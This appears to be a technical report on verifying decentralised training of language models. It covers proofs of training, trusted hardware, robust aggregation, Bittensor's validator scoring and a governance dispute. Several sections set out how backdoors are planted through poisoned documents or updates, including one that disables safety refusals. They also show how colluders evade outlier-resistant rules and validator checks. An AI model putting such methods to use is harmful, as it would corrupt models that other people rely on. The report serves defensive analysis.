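The trainer first publishes fingerprints that commit it to particular data and weights. It then rewrites each training step as a large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which the proof fails if the trainer swaps in unapproved text, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. The proof reveals none of the text, gradients or optimizer values.

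A simple test for matrix multiplication shows how checking can take less work than computing. Suppose a trainer claims that:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies both sides by the vector (1, 2). On the left, the second matrix turns (1, 2) into (17, 23), and the first turns that into (63, 143). The matrix on the right also turns (1, 2) into (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the trainer had written 51 instead of 50, the right side would have given (63, 145). For large matrices, this test takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a false answer is very unlikely to pass if the random numbers come from a large range. Proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, which also keep the matrices secret.

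Secrecy matters less in a run like Covenant-72B, where everyone could read the uploads. The benefit for an open network is that anyone could check a peer's work without redoing it.

Producing the proof is the hard part. The largest models for which anyone has proved training steps have 13 billion weights, but those proofs cover only LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, LoRA typically trains about 82,000 numbers instead of 26 million. The system that produced these proofs, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

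Pretraining changes every weight, and proofs of such updates have covered far smaller models. *zkDL* (2023) reports taking less than a second to prove each update to an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. Another system, Kaizen, took 22 minutes to prove each update to an image classifier of about the same size, according to Srivastava and colleagues.

If proving pretraining also took 1,000 times as long as doing it, proving one peer's 20-minute round in Covenant-72B would take about two weeks on the same hardware. Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out that the work of proving an entire training run grows in proportion to the number of iterations.

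Proving that training was done takes so much computation partly because proof systems need exact integers, while AI chips get their speed from calculating with short, rounded numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, so proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, though only one layer's share is needed at a time. Better hardware could help, but of the 20 accelerators for such proofs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tested on machine learning.

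Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU performs in ordinary training. They convert the model to fixed-point numbers and prove that version, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out.

### The 2026 proposal for frontier pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose avoiding both problems by proving only a random sample of the floating-point operations that the GPUs performed. Their proposal is meant for governments that might want to check whether an AI company kept within an agreed limit on computation.

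The company would commit to its training procedure, data and starting weights in advance, and publish fingerprints of intermediate results at every step. An auditor would later pick a step and some of the numbers in it. The company would rerun the step and give a zero-knowledge proof that those numbers followed from the committed inputs. The auditor would also record fingerprints of the traffic between machines, because otherwise the company could invent a consistent history for training that never took place.

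For a model with 405 billion weights, they project that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the arithmetic repeatable. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000-fold. The new system doesn't exist yet. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems.

They consider the riskiest of these to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass that calculates gradients, for a model with at least a million weights. They write that nobody has demonstrated one, but *zkDL* reports proofs for ten million weights. They may mean a proof of the floating-point calculation, which would be new.

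The sampling is good at finding widespread errors. Checking 4,605 random numbers in a result will almost certainly expose a fault that affects at least 1% of the result. If only one number in a million is wrong, the chance of catching an error is about 0.5%. The sampling may be enough to enforce a limit on total computation, but it is weak protection against attacks like the one Su and colleagues used on proof-of-learning, which concentrated its changes in a few places.

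The design also assumes one company training in one data centre, and leaves training across several data centres to future work. An open network would need a trustworthy observer on every contributor's connection.

### Trusted hardware

Some chips can vouch for the software they run. The process, called attestation, usually goes like this:

1. The chip maker builds a private key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
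2. When a protected program starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of it and shields it from the machine's owner.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint, together with a fresh random number from the verifier so that the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

This would close the gap in Pluralis's client check, because a contributor could no longer get approval for the official program and then run an altered one. No one has to repeat any training, and Xia and colleagues describe the approach as fast. Running in protected mode is somewhat slower, as Srivastava and colleagues note of Nvidia's H100.

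The network must trust the chip maker to keep its signing keys secret, certify only genuine chips and withdraw certificates after learning of a flaw. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that this technology is a poor basis for international agreements because a handful of firms control it. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

Attackers have also broken trusted processors. Some inferred secrets from timing or patterns of memory access, and others exploited design flaws or attached equipment to the circuit board. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracted the attestation key from even one GPU would void all the guarantees, since they could then sign reports for software that never ran. The risk is greater in an open network than in a guarded data centre, because the person with a motive to break the chip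 owns it and can work on it undisturbed.

Attestation would narrow participation too. Consumer graphics cards generally lack the feature, and Agora relied on them almost entirely.

### Correct training on bad data

A perfect proof of training would catch peer B, the copier from the earlier example. If the specification allowed only the assigned text, the proof would also catch peer D, which added passages that taught the model to write insecure code.

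But if peers may add text of their own, as in Templar-1B, D can declare the passages as part of its data and prove that it trained on them correctly. An honest peer can cause the same harm if someone has planted those passages on a website and the operator includes that site in the training text. If the operator makes a mistake in the settings, such as a learning rate ten times too high, every peer can prove that it followed instructions while the model gets worse. A network would still need to inspect its data and measure the loss.

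### What the methods cost, and who uses them

| Method | What it relies on | What a pass shows | Reported cost | Largest model in training tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed delegation (Arun and colleagues) | At least one honest trainer; identical arithmetic | The accepted result follows the specification exactly | At least two runs, each 67% to 374% slower for the billion-weight model | About 1 billion weights; 8 billion with LoRA |
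| Optimistic training with rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | An honest auditor that can repeat the training | The auditor's weights match exactly | 1.2–1.4 times the usual time for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor | 117 million |
| Incentive security (Zhao and colleagues) | Trainers that care only about pay; mostly honest verifiers | The sampled stages were correct, and cheating would probably have lost money | 6.1% of training time per verifier | Small image classifiers |
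| Zero-knowledge proofs | Sound cryptography | The trainer carried out the specified steps | About 1,000 times the step itself for LoRA | 13 billion with LoRA; about 10 million when all weights change |
| Sampled proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Repeatable arithmetic; an independent record of network traffic | The sampled operations were correct | 2% to 10% (estimate) | None yet |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, and a chip that nobody has broken | The approved program ran | Some slowdown | No pretraining test among these papers |

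Published accounts of INTELLECT-1, Psyche, Pluralis-8B, IOTA, Templar-1B and Covenant-72B don't describe using any of these methods. Much of the reason is the overhead the methods add. Covenant AI also wanted its peers to improve their training code, and a procedure fixed in advance would prevent that.

Gensyn is the company closest to using such a method, but it has started with running finished models. Its *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)* gives identical outputs when people run a model on different supported hardware, but does not cover training. The page for its collaborative training system, *RL Swarm*, listed no official runs in May 2026, and Gensyn has archived its test-network products. *Gensyn's Vision*, a project summary on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, reports that the main network opened in April 2026 with a prediction market as its first application, and lists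 "auditable training" among the products planned for the third quarter.

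## Harmful updates that look like honest work

A peer can do all its training, lower the loss and still harm the model. Some attackers try to break the run, for example by sending numbers so large that the model stops working. More patient ones may lower the model's quality slightly in every round. Others may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Peer D, from the earlier example, did this when it taught the model to write insecure code after a certain phrase.

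An operator notices a broken run within a round or two and can go back to a checkpoint. An attack that only lowers the model's quality is harder to spot because nobody knows how good the model would otherwise have been. A backdoor may have no effect on ordinary use, so a defence that stops the crudest attacks can fail completely against it.

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may deviate from the protocol in any way, through malice or fault. The term covers faults because a broken chip, like an attacker, can produce enormous numbers.

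### Limiting the size of an update

Suppose 20 peers propose changes to a weight of 1.00, and the outer learning rate is 1. If all of them send 0.10, the weight falls to 0.90. If one peer reverses the sign and multiplies its number by 1,000, it sends −100. The average is then about −4.9, and the weight jumps to about 5.9. Adding honest peers doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can send a larger number.

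In Templar-1B, Lidin and colleagues divided each compressed update by its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values), so every selected peer had equal influence. For Covenant-72B, they scaled updates relative to the median norm. If either method shrinks the attacker's −100 to −0.10, the average is 0.09 and the weight falls to 0.91, almost where it should be. Normalization did not slow convergence in Templar-1B's simulations with honest peers. But giving every update the same norm also enlarges small updates, so a peer that sends faint random noise gets as much influence as one that trained.

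These methods limit the size of an update but not its direction. With 20 equal contributors, each peer supplies 5% of the update, and the shares of colluding peers add up, whether the peers are separate people or easily created identities with one owner. Five peers sending −0.10 would halve the change to the weight in the example, and ten would cancel it.

Colluders can have a disproportionate influence because honest peers train on different text and their updates partly cancel. Suppose 20 updates are averaged, each with a norm of 1, and any two honest ones have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The 15 honest peers then contribute a change with a norm of 0.30. Five colluders who all push in the same direction contribute 0.25, nearly as much.

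Templar-1B also used only the signs of the averaged update, but without normalization, one huge upload could still have determined nearly all the signs. Taking signs can magnify a small push. If the honest contributions to some weight add up to 0.001 and the attacker's is −0.002, the total is negative and the weight moves a full step the wrong way.

### Rules that resist outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot distort much. For example, suppose four honest peers and an attacker, X, send updates for two weights: P sends (8, 10), Q (10, 12), R (12, 10), S (10, 9) and X (−100, −100). The honest peers' updates average (10, 10.25).

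- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. For the first weight, the values in order are −100, 8, 10, 10 and 12, so the result is 10.
- Krum picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. To allow for *f* attackers among *n* peers, it adds up each update's squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. Here that means two neighbours. S has the lowest total, 10, while X has more than 47,000.
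- Centred clipping looks for a central point, **x**, at which the pulls of all the updates balance. An update pulls harder the further away it is, but only up to a distance τ:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\mathbf{g}_i - \mathbf{x}) \, \min\left\{1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \mathbf{g}_i - \mathbf{x} \rVert}\right\} = 0$$

Here **g**ᵢ is the update from peer *i*. With τ set to 4, X shifts the result no more than a peer at distance 4 would, even if X sends minus one million.

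| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (−12.0, −11.8) |
| Average after shrinking X to the median norm | (5.8, 6.0) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (10, 10) |
| Krum | (10, 9) |
| Centred clipping, τ = 4 | (9.3, 9.5) |

Krum uses only one peer's update, so it loses the benefit of averaging. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. People often preferred it in practice, but there was no proof that it was robust until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) provided one.

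### Honest majorities and similar data

All of these rules require most of the updates to be honest. Krum's guarantee holds only if *n*, the number of updates, is at least 2*f* + 3, where *f* is the number of attackers, according to *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026). With the 17 updates of a typical round in Covenant-72B, it would cover at most seven attackers, so it would not hold against an owner with eight identities on the list. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) used Krum with only four participants. It worked in the tests, but the guarantee requires at least five participants even for one attacker.

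The rules also rely on honest updates resembling one another. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) notes that Krum performs much worse when participants have different kinds of data. A peer that trains on an unusual language or subject can look like an attacker. *Vision Paper* (2026) gives the example of a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads misinformation about those institutions. The community's and the attacker's updates may be indistinguishable, and according to the paper, no known method can separate them. Pretraining networks can reduce this problem by assigning every peer a random sample of the same text, but Templar-1B also let peers add their own text.

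Attackers can exploit the normal variation between honest peers. If five honest peers send the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median is 10. Two colluders who both send 8.5 move it to 9, although 8.5 is within the honest range. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that an update can look small for every weight and still be large overall, because the model has so many weights.

Compression also makes the median and Krum less useful at the scale of a language model. Each peer in Covenant-72B sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update. If 20 peers chose positions independently, an average of 0.3 of them would send a value for any given weight. Their choices probably overlap more, but unless about half the peers send a value for the same weight, the median is zero and the weight doesn't change. Krum would have little basis for choosing between updates, because updates with the same norm and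 no positions in common are all equally far apart, whatever their values.

Comparing individual updates would make traffic less of a problem in Covenant-72B, where every peer already downloaded all the selected updates, than in INTELLECT-1. Nodes in INTELLECT-1 mostly received running totals, so they would have had to send much more data to make the comparison. Lidin and colleagues chose simple normalization for Templar-1B partly because many more sophisticated methods add considerable overhead or slow convergence.

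### An early design for open collaborations

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues tackled the traffic problem in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, whose entry test for newcomers came up in connection with Sybil attacks. Their system combines centred clipping with random checks:

1. A public random number determines which data each peer uses for the next step.
2. Each peer computes a gradient, publishes fingerprints of it and cuts it into slices, one for each peer.
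3. Every peer combines the slices it receives by centred clipping and returns the result. The others check the result with a random test, much like the one for matrix multiplication in zero-knowledge proofs.
4. Randomly chosen validators recompute some peers' gradients. If a validator reports a mismatch, all peers repeat the calculation and ban whichever of the two was wrong.

Clipping limits the damage in any one step, and the random checks limit how many steps an attacker can spoil before someone notices. The checks could also catch a backdoor that has no effect on the loss, because the public random number determines the training data and a peer that trained on other text would have the wrong gradient.

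Gorbunov and colleagues first tested the system on an image classifier with 16 peers, seven of them malicious. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them, usually within 150 steps. With one validator per step, training recovered from every attack except the one in which colluders keep their values within the normal range. Recovering from that attack required two validators, an eighth of the computing power. Most of the other defences they tested failed against most of the attacks, and with the coordinate-wise median the model did not converge even when nobody attacked.

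They also pretrained ALBERT-large, a small language model, on 16 machines, seven of them malicious. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than restarting training would have taken. With no attackers, the defence raised the loss by at most 1.3%. They left out the attack that had needed two validators because it was hard to carry out efficiently across real machines.

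The extra traffic for the checks does not grow with model size, but the peers still exchange full gradients at every step, which is impractical over home connections for a model as large as Covenant-72B. A validator for Covenant-72B would also have to repeat 30 training steps to check one update, instead of computing one gradient.

### Why a loss check misses rare behaviour

Gauntlet's LossScore measures how much an update lowers the loss on a sample of text. It works well against updates that make the model worse in general, but a backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on text that contains the trigger.

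Suppose the trigger occurs in one sequence per million. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 sequences contains it at least once is:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.1\%$$

For a 95% chance of sampling the trigger, the validator would need about three million sequences, more than 500 times as many as a peer in Covenant-72B trained on in a round. Even if the sample contained the trigger, the validator might miss the backdoor. If the backdoor raised the loss on that one sequence by 2, the average over 1,000 sequences would rise by only 0.002, which could easily be mistaken for noise. An attacker could also choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, in which case no sample would be large enough.

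Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random text does not help here. Peer D trained on its assigned text and would pass.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred such documents were too few, but 250 created a working backdoor in models of every size, although the largest was trained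 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours may need more documents. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that usually follows pretraining.

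The figure of 250 documents does not apply directly to a peer's updates. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens, less than 4% of what a peer in Covenant-72B processed in one round. But the network would average that peer's update with about 16 others, and compression would discard most of the update. Souly and colleagues also found that backdoors needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch, perhaps because a model has to learn the behaviour over several steps. However, a peer can try again in later rounds, or alter its update directly without using any documents.

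Poisoned documents and poisoned updates need different defences. An operator can search and filter text before training, but cannot inspect an update the same way because it is a long list of numbers. Robust aggregation, which limits the influence of outlying updates, cannot help when honest peers learn a backdoor from a poisoned website in the training text, because their harmful updates are not outliers.

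### Experiments with backdoors in decentralised training

Recent experiments have tested backdoors in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a model with a billion weights into four stages and gave an attacker control of the second. The trigger reduced the share of safe responses to dangerous requests from 80% to 6%, while the validation loss barely changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked for about 60% of these requests, though a cruder version of the attack did not survive.

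The attacker in this experiment never handled the text, so keeping outsiders out of the first and last stages, as Pluralis did in Agora, would not have prevented the attack. But Agora also averages each machine's weights with those of others on the same stage, which should dilute a backdoor. The monitoring system of Dolatabadi and colleagues might not catch a backdoor. Most of the attacks it missed in tests barely raised the loss, but a backdoor can be dangerous without affecting the loss.

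Backdoors can also spread through averaging. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had 16 machines fine-tune a model and average their changes with those of their neighbours. One attacker trained its copy to refuse any request that contained a trigger. By the last round, the worst-affected honest machine refused up to 78% of such requests, compared with 5% without an attacker. The backdoor had little effect in the first 12 rounds, so an early test would have missed it.

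The CHORUS defence judges models by their behaviour, so it does not need to know the trigger. Each machine prompts the models it receives, compares results with the other recipients and rejects models that suspiciously imitate or repeat refusals. Without CHORUS, the attacker's neighbours refused 48–63% of triggered requests on average, and with it they refused at most 2.2%. It wrongly rejected no more than 4.7% of honest updates. But CHORUS looks specifically for refusals, and it needs most of each machine's neighbours to be honest. A model in early pretraining can't yet follow instructions, so validators would need different tests at that stage.

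Networks that exchange text instead of weights are also vulnerable. Blagoev and colleagues ran reinforcement learning experiments in which attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time within 50 rounds of training. The best defences blocked all of the attacks, but they could examine readable answers, which pseudo-gradients do not provide.

None of these experiments tested pretraining with compressed pseudo-gradients, so they do not show how hard it would be to plant a backdoor in a run like Covenant-72B.

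### What the open runs have reported

Lidin and colleagues write that normalization greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine peers in Templar-1B, but do not say how many such peers there were or what the peers did. For Covenant-72B, they mention only low-quality updates and suspected copying. The other known incidents, such as the Christmas Day attack on Templar and the attacks on IOTA soon after its launch, were noticeable because they disrupted the networks. Hostile peers may have had little opportunity to harm Pluralis-8B, since outsiders seem to have supplied only a small share of its computing power.

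The lack of reported backdoors is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose a run's model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and that ordinary use and testing would reveal one backdoor in 20. Hearing of no backdoor then lowers the estimate only from 1% to about 0.95%. The models so far may also have been too weak, or too little used, to be worth attacking.

An operator could get better evidence by planting a harmless trigger in a test run, without telling the validators, and seeing whether they reject the update.

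## Who checks the validators

A planted trigger would test the validators as well as the model. Scoring lets an open network accept work from peers it doesn't trust, but only if it can trust the validators, so it has good reason to test them. In Templar-1B and Covenant-72B, validators' scores decided which peers earned tokens and whose updates went into the model. A validator could give high scores to a peer it secretly owned, or save money by making its scores up.

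Bittensor has several validators score the same peers and pays each validator according to how closely its scores agree with the others'.

### How Yuma consensus combines scores

The blockchain combines the scores by a procedure that Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out:

1. Each validator submits a list of scores, one for each peer, that add up to 1. Bittensor calls these scores weights.
2. For each peer, the chain finds a benchmark, the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded.
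3. It clips any score above the benchmark down to the benchmark.
4. It multiplies each clipped score by the validator's share of the stake and adds up the results for each peer. The peers divide their pay in proportion to these totals.
5. Each validator earns a share of what the peers it backed earn. This share, called a bond, depends on the validator's stake and its score for the peer. By default, the clipped part of a score earns nothing.

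If *Sᵢ* is validator *i*'s share of the stake and *Wᵢⱼ* its score for peer *j*, the benchmark and the peer's total are:

$$\overline{W}_j = \max\Big\{w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge 0.5\Big\}, \qquad R_j = \sum_i S_i \min\big(W_{ij}, \overline{W}_j\big)$$

Peers and validators each receive 41% of the tokens that a subnet pays out, and the subnet's owner takes the other 18%.

Suppose validators 1 and 2 score honestly, while validator 3 owns peer F, which does no work. The table shows the result for two divisions of the stake. In one, validators 1, 2 and 3 hold 40%, 35% and 25%. In the other, validator 3 holds 60%, and validators 1 and 2 share the rest.

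| Peer | Score from validator 1 | Validator 2 | Validator 3 | Benchmark and pay if validator 3 has 25% | Benchmark and pay if it has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5; 55.2% | 0.1; 14.7% |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4; 44.8% | 0.1; 14.7% |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0; 0% | 0.8; 70.6% |

With 25% of the stake, validator 3 can't raise F's benchmark above zero, so F earns nothing. Validator 3 also loses most of its own income. After clipping, its scores add up to only 0.2, compared with 0.9 for each of the others, so it gets 7% of the validators' pay.

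With 60% of the stake, validator 3 sets every benchmark alone. F does nothing and collects most of the peers' pay, while validator 3 takes 88% of the validators' pay. The honest validators now lose most of their scores to clipping, because the formula measures accuracy only by agreement with the majority of stake. Validator 3 can also stake the tokens it earns, which increases its majority.

### How large a minority is dangerous

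Clipping lowers scores that are too high but does not raise ones that are too low. Suppose validator 3 has 25% of the stake and owns peer P, which works honestly. If it scores P at 0.55 and another peer, Q, at 0.45, P earns 55% of the peers' pay and validator 3 earns 26% of the validators' pay. If it instead scores P at 1 and Q at 0, P's share rises to 65% and validator 3's falls to 17%. Together they then earn 41.3% of the combined pay instead of 40.6%, because P gains slightly more than validator 3 loses.

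A more technical version of Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* simulates such attacks in networks with 64 validators and 448 peers. Honest validators held 60% of the stake and a colluding group held 40%. If honest validators agreed exactly, the colluders' peers had to do 40% of the useful work for the colluders to eventually gain a majority of the stake. That threshold fell to about 30% when honest validators' scores varied as much as they sometimes do in practice.

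The simulated validators had fairly similar stakes, so their errors largely cancelled out. In a network where one honest validator held most of the stake, that validator's errors would set the benchmarks. Requiring support from more than half of the stake would not solve the problem of collusion. In the simulations, a 60% threshold gave no protection once honest validators held less than 60% of the stake.

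Yuma consensus also governs only pay. In Templar-1B, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of selected peers and the checkpoints for newcomers, and other validators' scores could not change that list. In the table's first case, validator 1 would have had this role with only 40% of the stake. The other validators could have cut the pay of the peer it favoured, but that peer's updates would still have gone into the model.

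### When checking doesn't pay

A validator may also be lazy rather than dishonest. Suppose checking a piece of work costs a validator 1 token, and finding a cheat earns a bonus of 50. Checking then pays only if more than one piece in 50 is fake. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. If checks deter cheating so well that the rate falls below the threshold, validators earn more by approving everything without checking, and cheating becomes safe again.

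Researchers call the incentive for verifiers to skip checks the verifier's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail" and checking costs anything, no payment rule makes honesty the best choice for both trainers and verifiers. In their experiments, verifiers could profit from skipping some of their checks even when a substantial share of trainers cheated.

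A Bittensor validator that reported random scores would usually disagree with the others and lose income. But a validator can copy the others' scores, because they are public on the blockchain.

A validator can earn more by copying than by doing honest work. Suppose three honest validators with equal stake give peer P scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and give peer Q scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both benchmarks are 0.5, so the first and third validators each lose 0.1 to clipping. A fourth validator with the same stake submits the previous round's benchmarks, 0.5 and 0.5, and loses nothing. It earns 11% more than each of those two without testing any updates. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators used this strategy.

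High returns also attract stake, because token owners who don't run a validator can delegate their tokens to one. By default, the validator keeps 18% of what those tokens earn. Copiers with better returns therefore gain voting power. If copiers hold more than half of the stake and all repeat the last benchmarks, the benchmarks stop changing, and a new peer stays at zero however well it works.

### Hiding the scores

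Bittensor counters score copying by publishing validators' scores late. The feature is off until a subnet's owner enables it. The chain then encrypts each validator's scores and decrypts them automatically after a set delay, 72 minutes by default, so copiers have only old scores to work from. In an earlier version, validators had to reveal their own scores. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that some validators could wait to see the others' scores, then withhold their own if revealing those scores would hurt them.

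*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind the network, estimated how well a delay would work. It used just under two days of real scores from 30 subnets and added an imaginary copier with 5% of the stake. On 20 subnets, a delay of 1.2 to 22.8 hours pushed the copier's return below that of the median validator. On the other ten, no delay tested was long enough.

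Even on those 20 subnets, copying earned more than delegating. A delegator gives up 18% of its earnings, and no delay reduced the return from copying to 18% below the median. Long delays also hurt new peers, who may lose their places before the chain counts their scores.

Concealing scores prevents copying only if the scores change during the delay, and Gauntlet's ratings change slowly. A validator that compared five of 50 peers per round would update each rating only about five times in 72 minutes, or about 51 of Templar's rounds, so a copier's scores might still be close to the current ones.

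### Planted flags

Zhao and colleagues' capture-the-flag protocol gives verifiers something to find even when nobody cheats. The trainer secretly marks some training stages, a fifth of them in the tests, by using a different random seed. These stages, called flags, still train the model properly, but a verifier that repeats one with the usual seed gets a different result. The protocol uses two kinds of flag, each with its own seed, so a verifier can't call every mismatch a flag without further work.

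1. The trainer publishes fingerprints of its results and of its list of flags.
2. Five verifiers contribute random numbers, which together determine the stages they all check.
3. Each verifier repeats those stages. If the usual seed gives a mismatch, it tries the seed for one kind of flag, and if that also fails, it reports the other kind.
4. Each verifier publishes a fingerprint of its findings before anyone reveals theirs, so nobody can copy. The majority then settles any disagreement.

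If finding a flag earns 11 times the cost of repeating one stage, an honest verifier makes an average profit of 1.1 times that cost per stage. A verifier that always reports "no flag" without checking is wrong a fifth of the time and pays twice the reward for each mistake, so it loses an average of 4.4 times that cost per stage.

The scheme tolerates at most two dishonest verifiers out of five. If two collude with the trainer, the chance of catching a faked stage falls from one half to one eighth, so the network has to check four times as many stages. An owner with several verifier identities could exceed the limit.

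Flags also depend on results that a verifier can reproduce exactly, but honest validators in Gauntlet can disagree about an update because they test it on different text. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* suggests occasionally giving validators work of known quality. In Gauntlet, this could be an update made of random noise, which an honest validator should rank near the bottom. If one item in 100 were a test, the penalty for failing would have to be roughly 100 times what a validator saved by skipping one check. Participants would also have to trust someone to plant the tests and keep them secret.

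The working paper also discusses peer prediction, which needs no known answers. In one version, two validators earn a bonus for agreeing about the same peer, minus a deduction for how often their scores match when they judge different peers. Validators that rate every peer "good" agree in both cases, so the deduction cancels the bonus.

### Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor's co-founder

All these remedies rely on rules that someone can change. A subnet's owner decides whether to conceal scores, and whoever controls upgrades to the blockchain can rewrite Yuma consensus. When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, controlled those upgrades.

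In the 9 April statement, which The Block reported, Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments to the company's subnets, removing its power to moderate its community channels, retiring its subnet infrastructure and timing large token sales to put pressure on it. Dare also alleged that Steeves controlled the triumvirate, the three people who manage network upgrades, and made changes "without process and without consensus".

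Steeves answered the four accusations the next day, again according to The Block. He denied being able to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' pay. He wrote that the sales had affected payments to the subnets, but only as any other holder's would, and that they came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism, and said he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the claim about the triumvirate.

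The two accounts of the payments are partly compatible, because a large holder can reduce a subnet's income by selling the subnet's tokens, even without the power to suspend payments. Templar had also been destroying at least 95% of its miners' tokens during the Crusades contest, which fits Steeves's description of that subnet. Covenant AI also sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, as it left, according to Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*.

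Bittensor's documentation supports part of Dare's wider complaint. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation authorise software upgrades and other privileged changes, and there is no on-chain voting. Under an older version, from December 2024, these changes also required a majority vote in a senate of leading validators. The documents show that a small group controlled upgrades, but not that Steeves controlled the group. He did give the foundation as his affiliation in the 2025 paper on Templar-1B by Lidin and colleagues.

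### Subnet 3 and the new ownership rules

Within four days of Covenant AI's departure, Steeves had rebuilt Subnet 3 with a new mechanism, renamed it Teutonic, and announced plans for much larger models (TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*). Steeves, the co-founder whom Dare had accused of controlling the network, now ran the subnet that had produced Covenant-72B.

Steeves also promised to change how subnet ownership is transferred. Under the old rules, according to Bittensor's *Conviction*, an owner could stop managing a subnet and keep collecting 18% of its tokens. A July 2026 network release introduced ownership based on conviction, a measure of how many of a subnet's tokens someone has locked and for how long. Conviction rises gradually towards the number of tokens locked, but the current owner's locked tokens count in full immediately.

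Under the rules in Bittensor's *Conviction locks*, a subnet that is at least a year old passes automatically to the participant with the most conviction, if that participant has more than 18% of the eligible tokens. The launch plan had set the threshold at 10%, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Supporters can lock their tokens on a challenger's behalf.

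The new rule lets token holders replace an owner who abandons the subnet. It also gives large holders more power, because locked tokens still count as stake. Someone who already dominates the scoring can use the same tokens to take over the subnet and its settings, including whether to conceal scores.

Conviction does not affect the three keys. Bittensor's developers had proposed replacing the current system before Covenant AI left, and TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* described that system as one that "centralizes authority". The later design adds two 16-member review bodies whose membership changes every 60 days. Bittensor had not released it as of June 2026, and warned that the review stage will add no check on the triumvirate until those bodies have members.

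## What open runs have trained and how far they are from the frontier

Control over an open network matters more if the network can produce a powerful model. Two runs that ended in 2026 give the best evidence so far on whether open networks can do this. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI reported in March, used more computation than any earlier training run over the internet. Pluralis-8B, which ran from 14 May to 23 June, was much smaller but relied mainly on consumer and workstation graphics cards.

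### Covenant-72B

The run trained a 72.7-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them from DCLM, a public collection of web text. Communication took up about 6% of each round, compared with 18% in INTELLECT-1, whose model was a seventh of the size.

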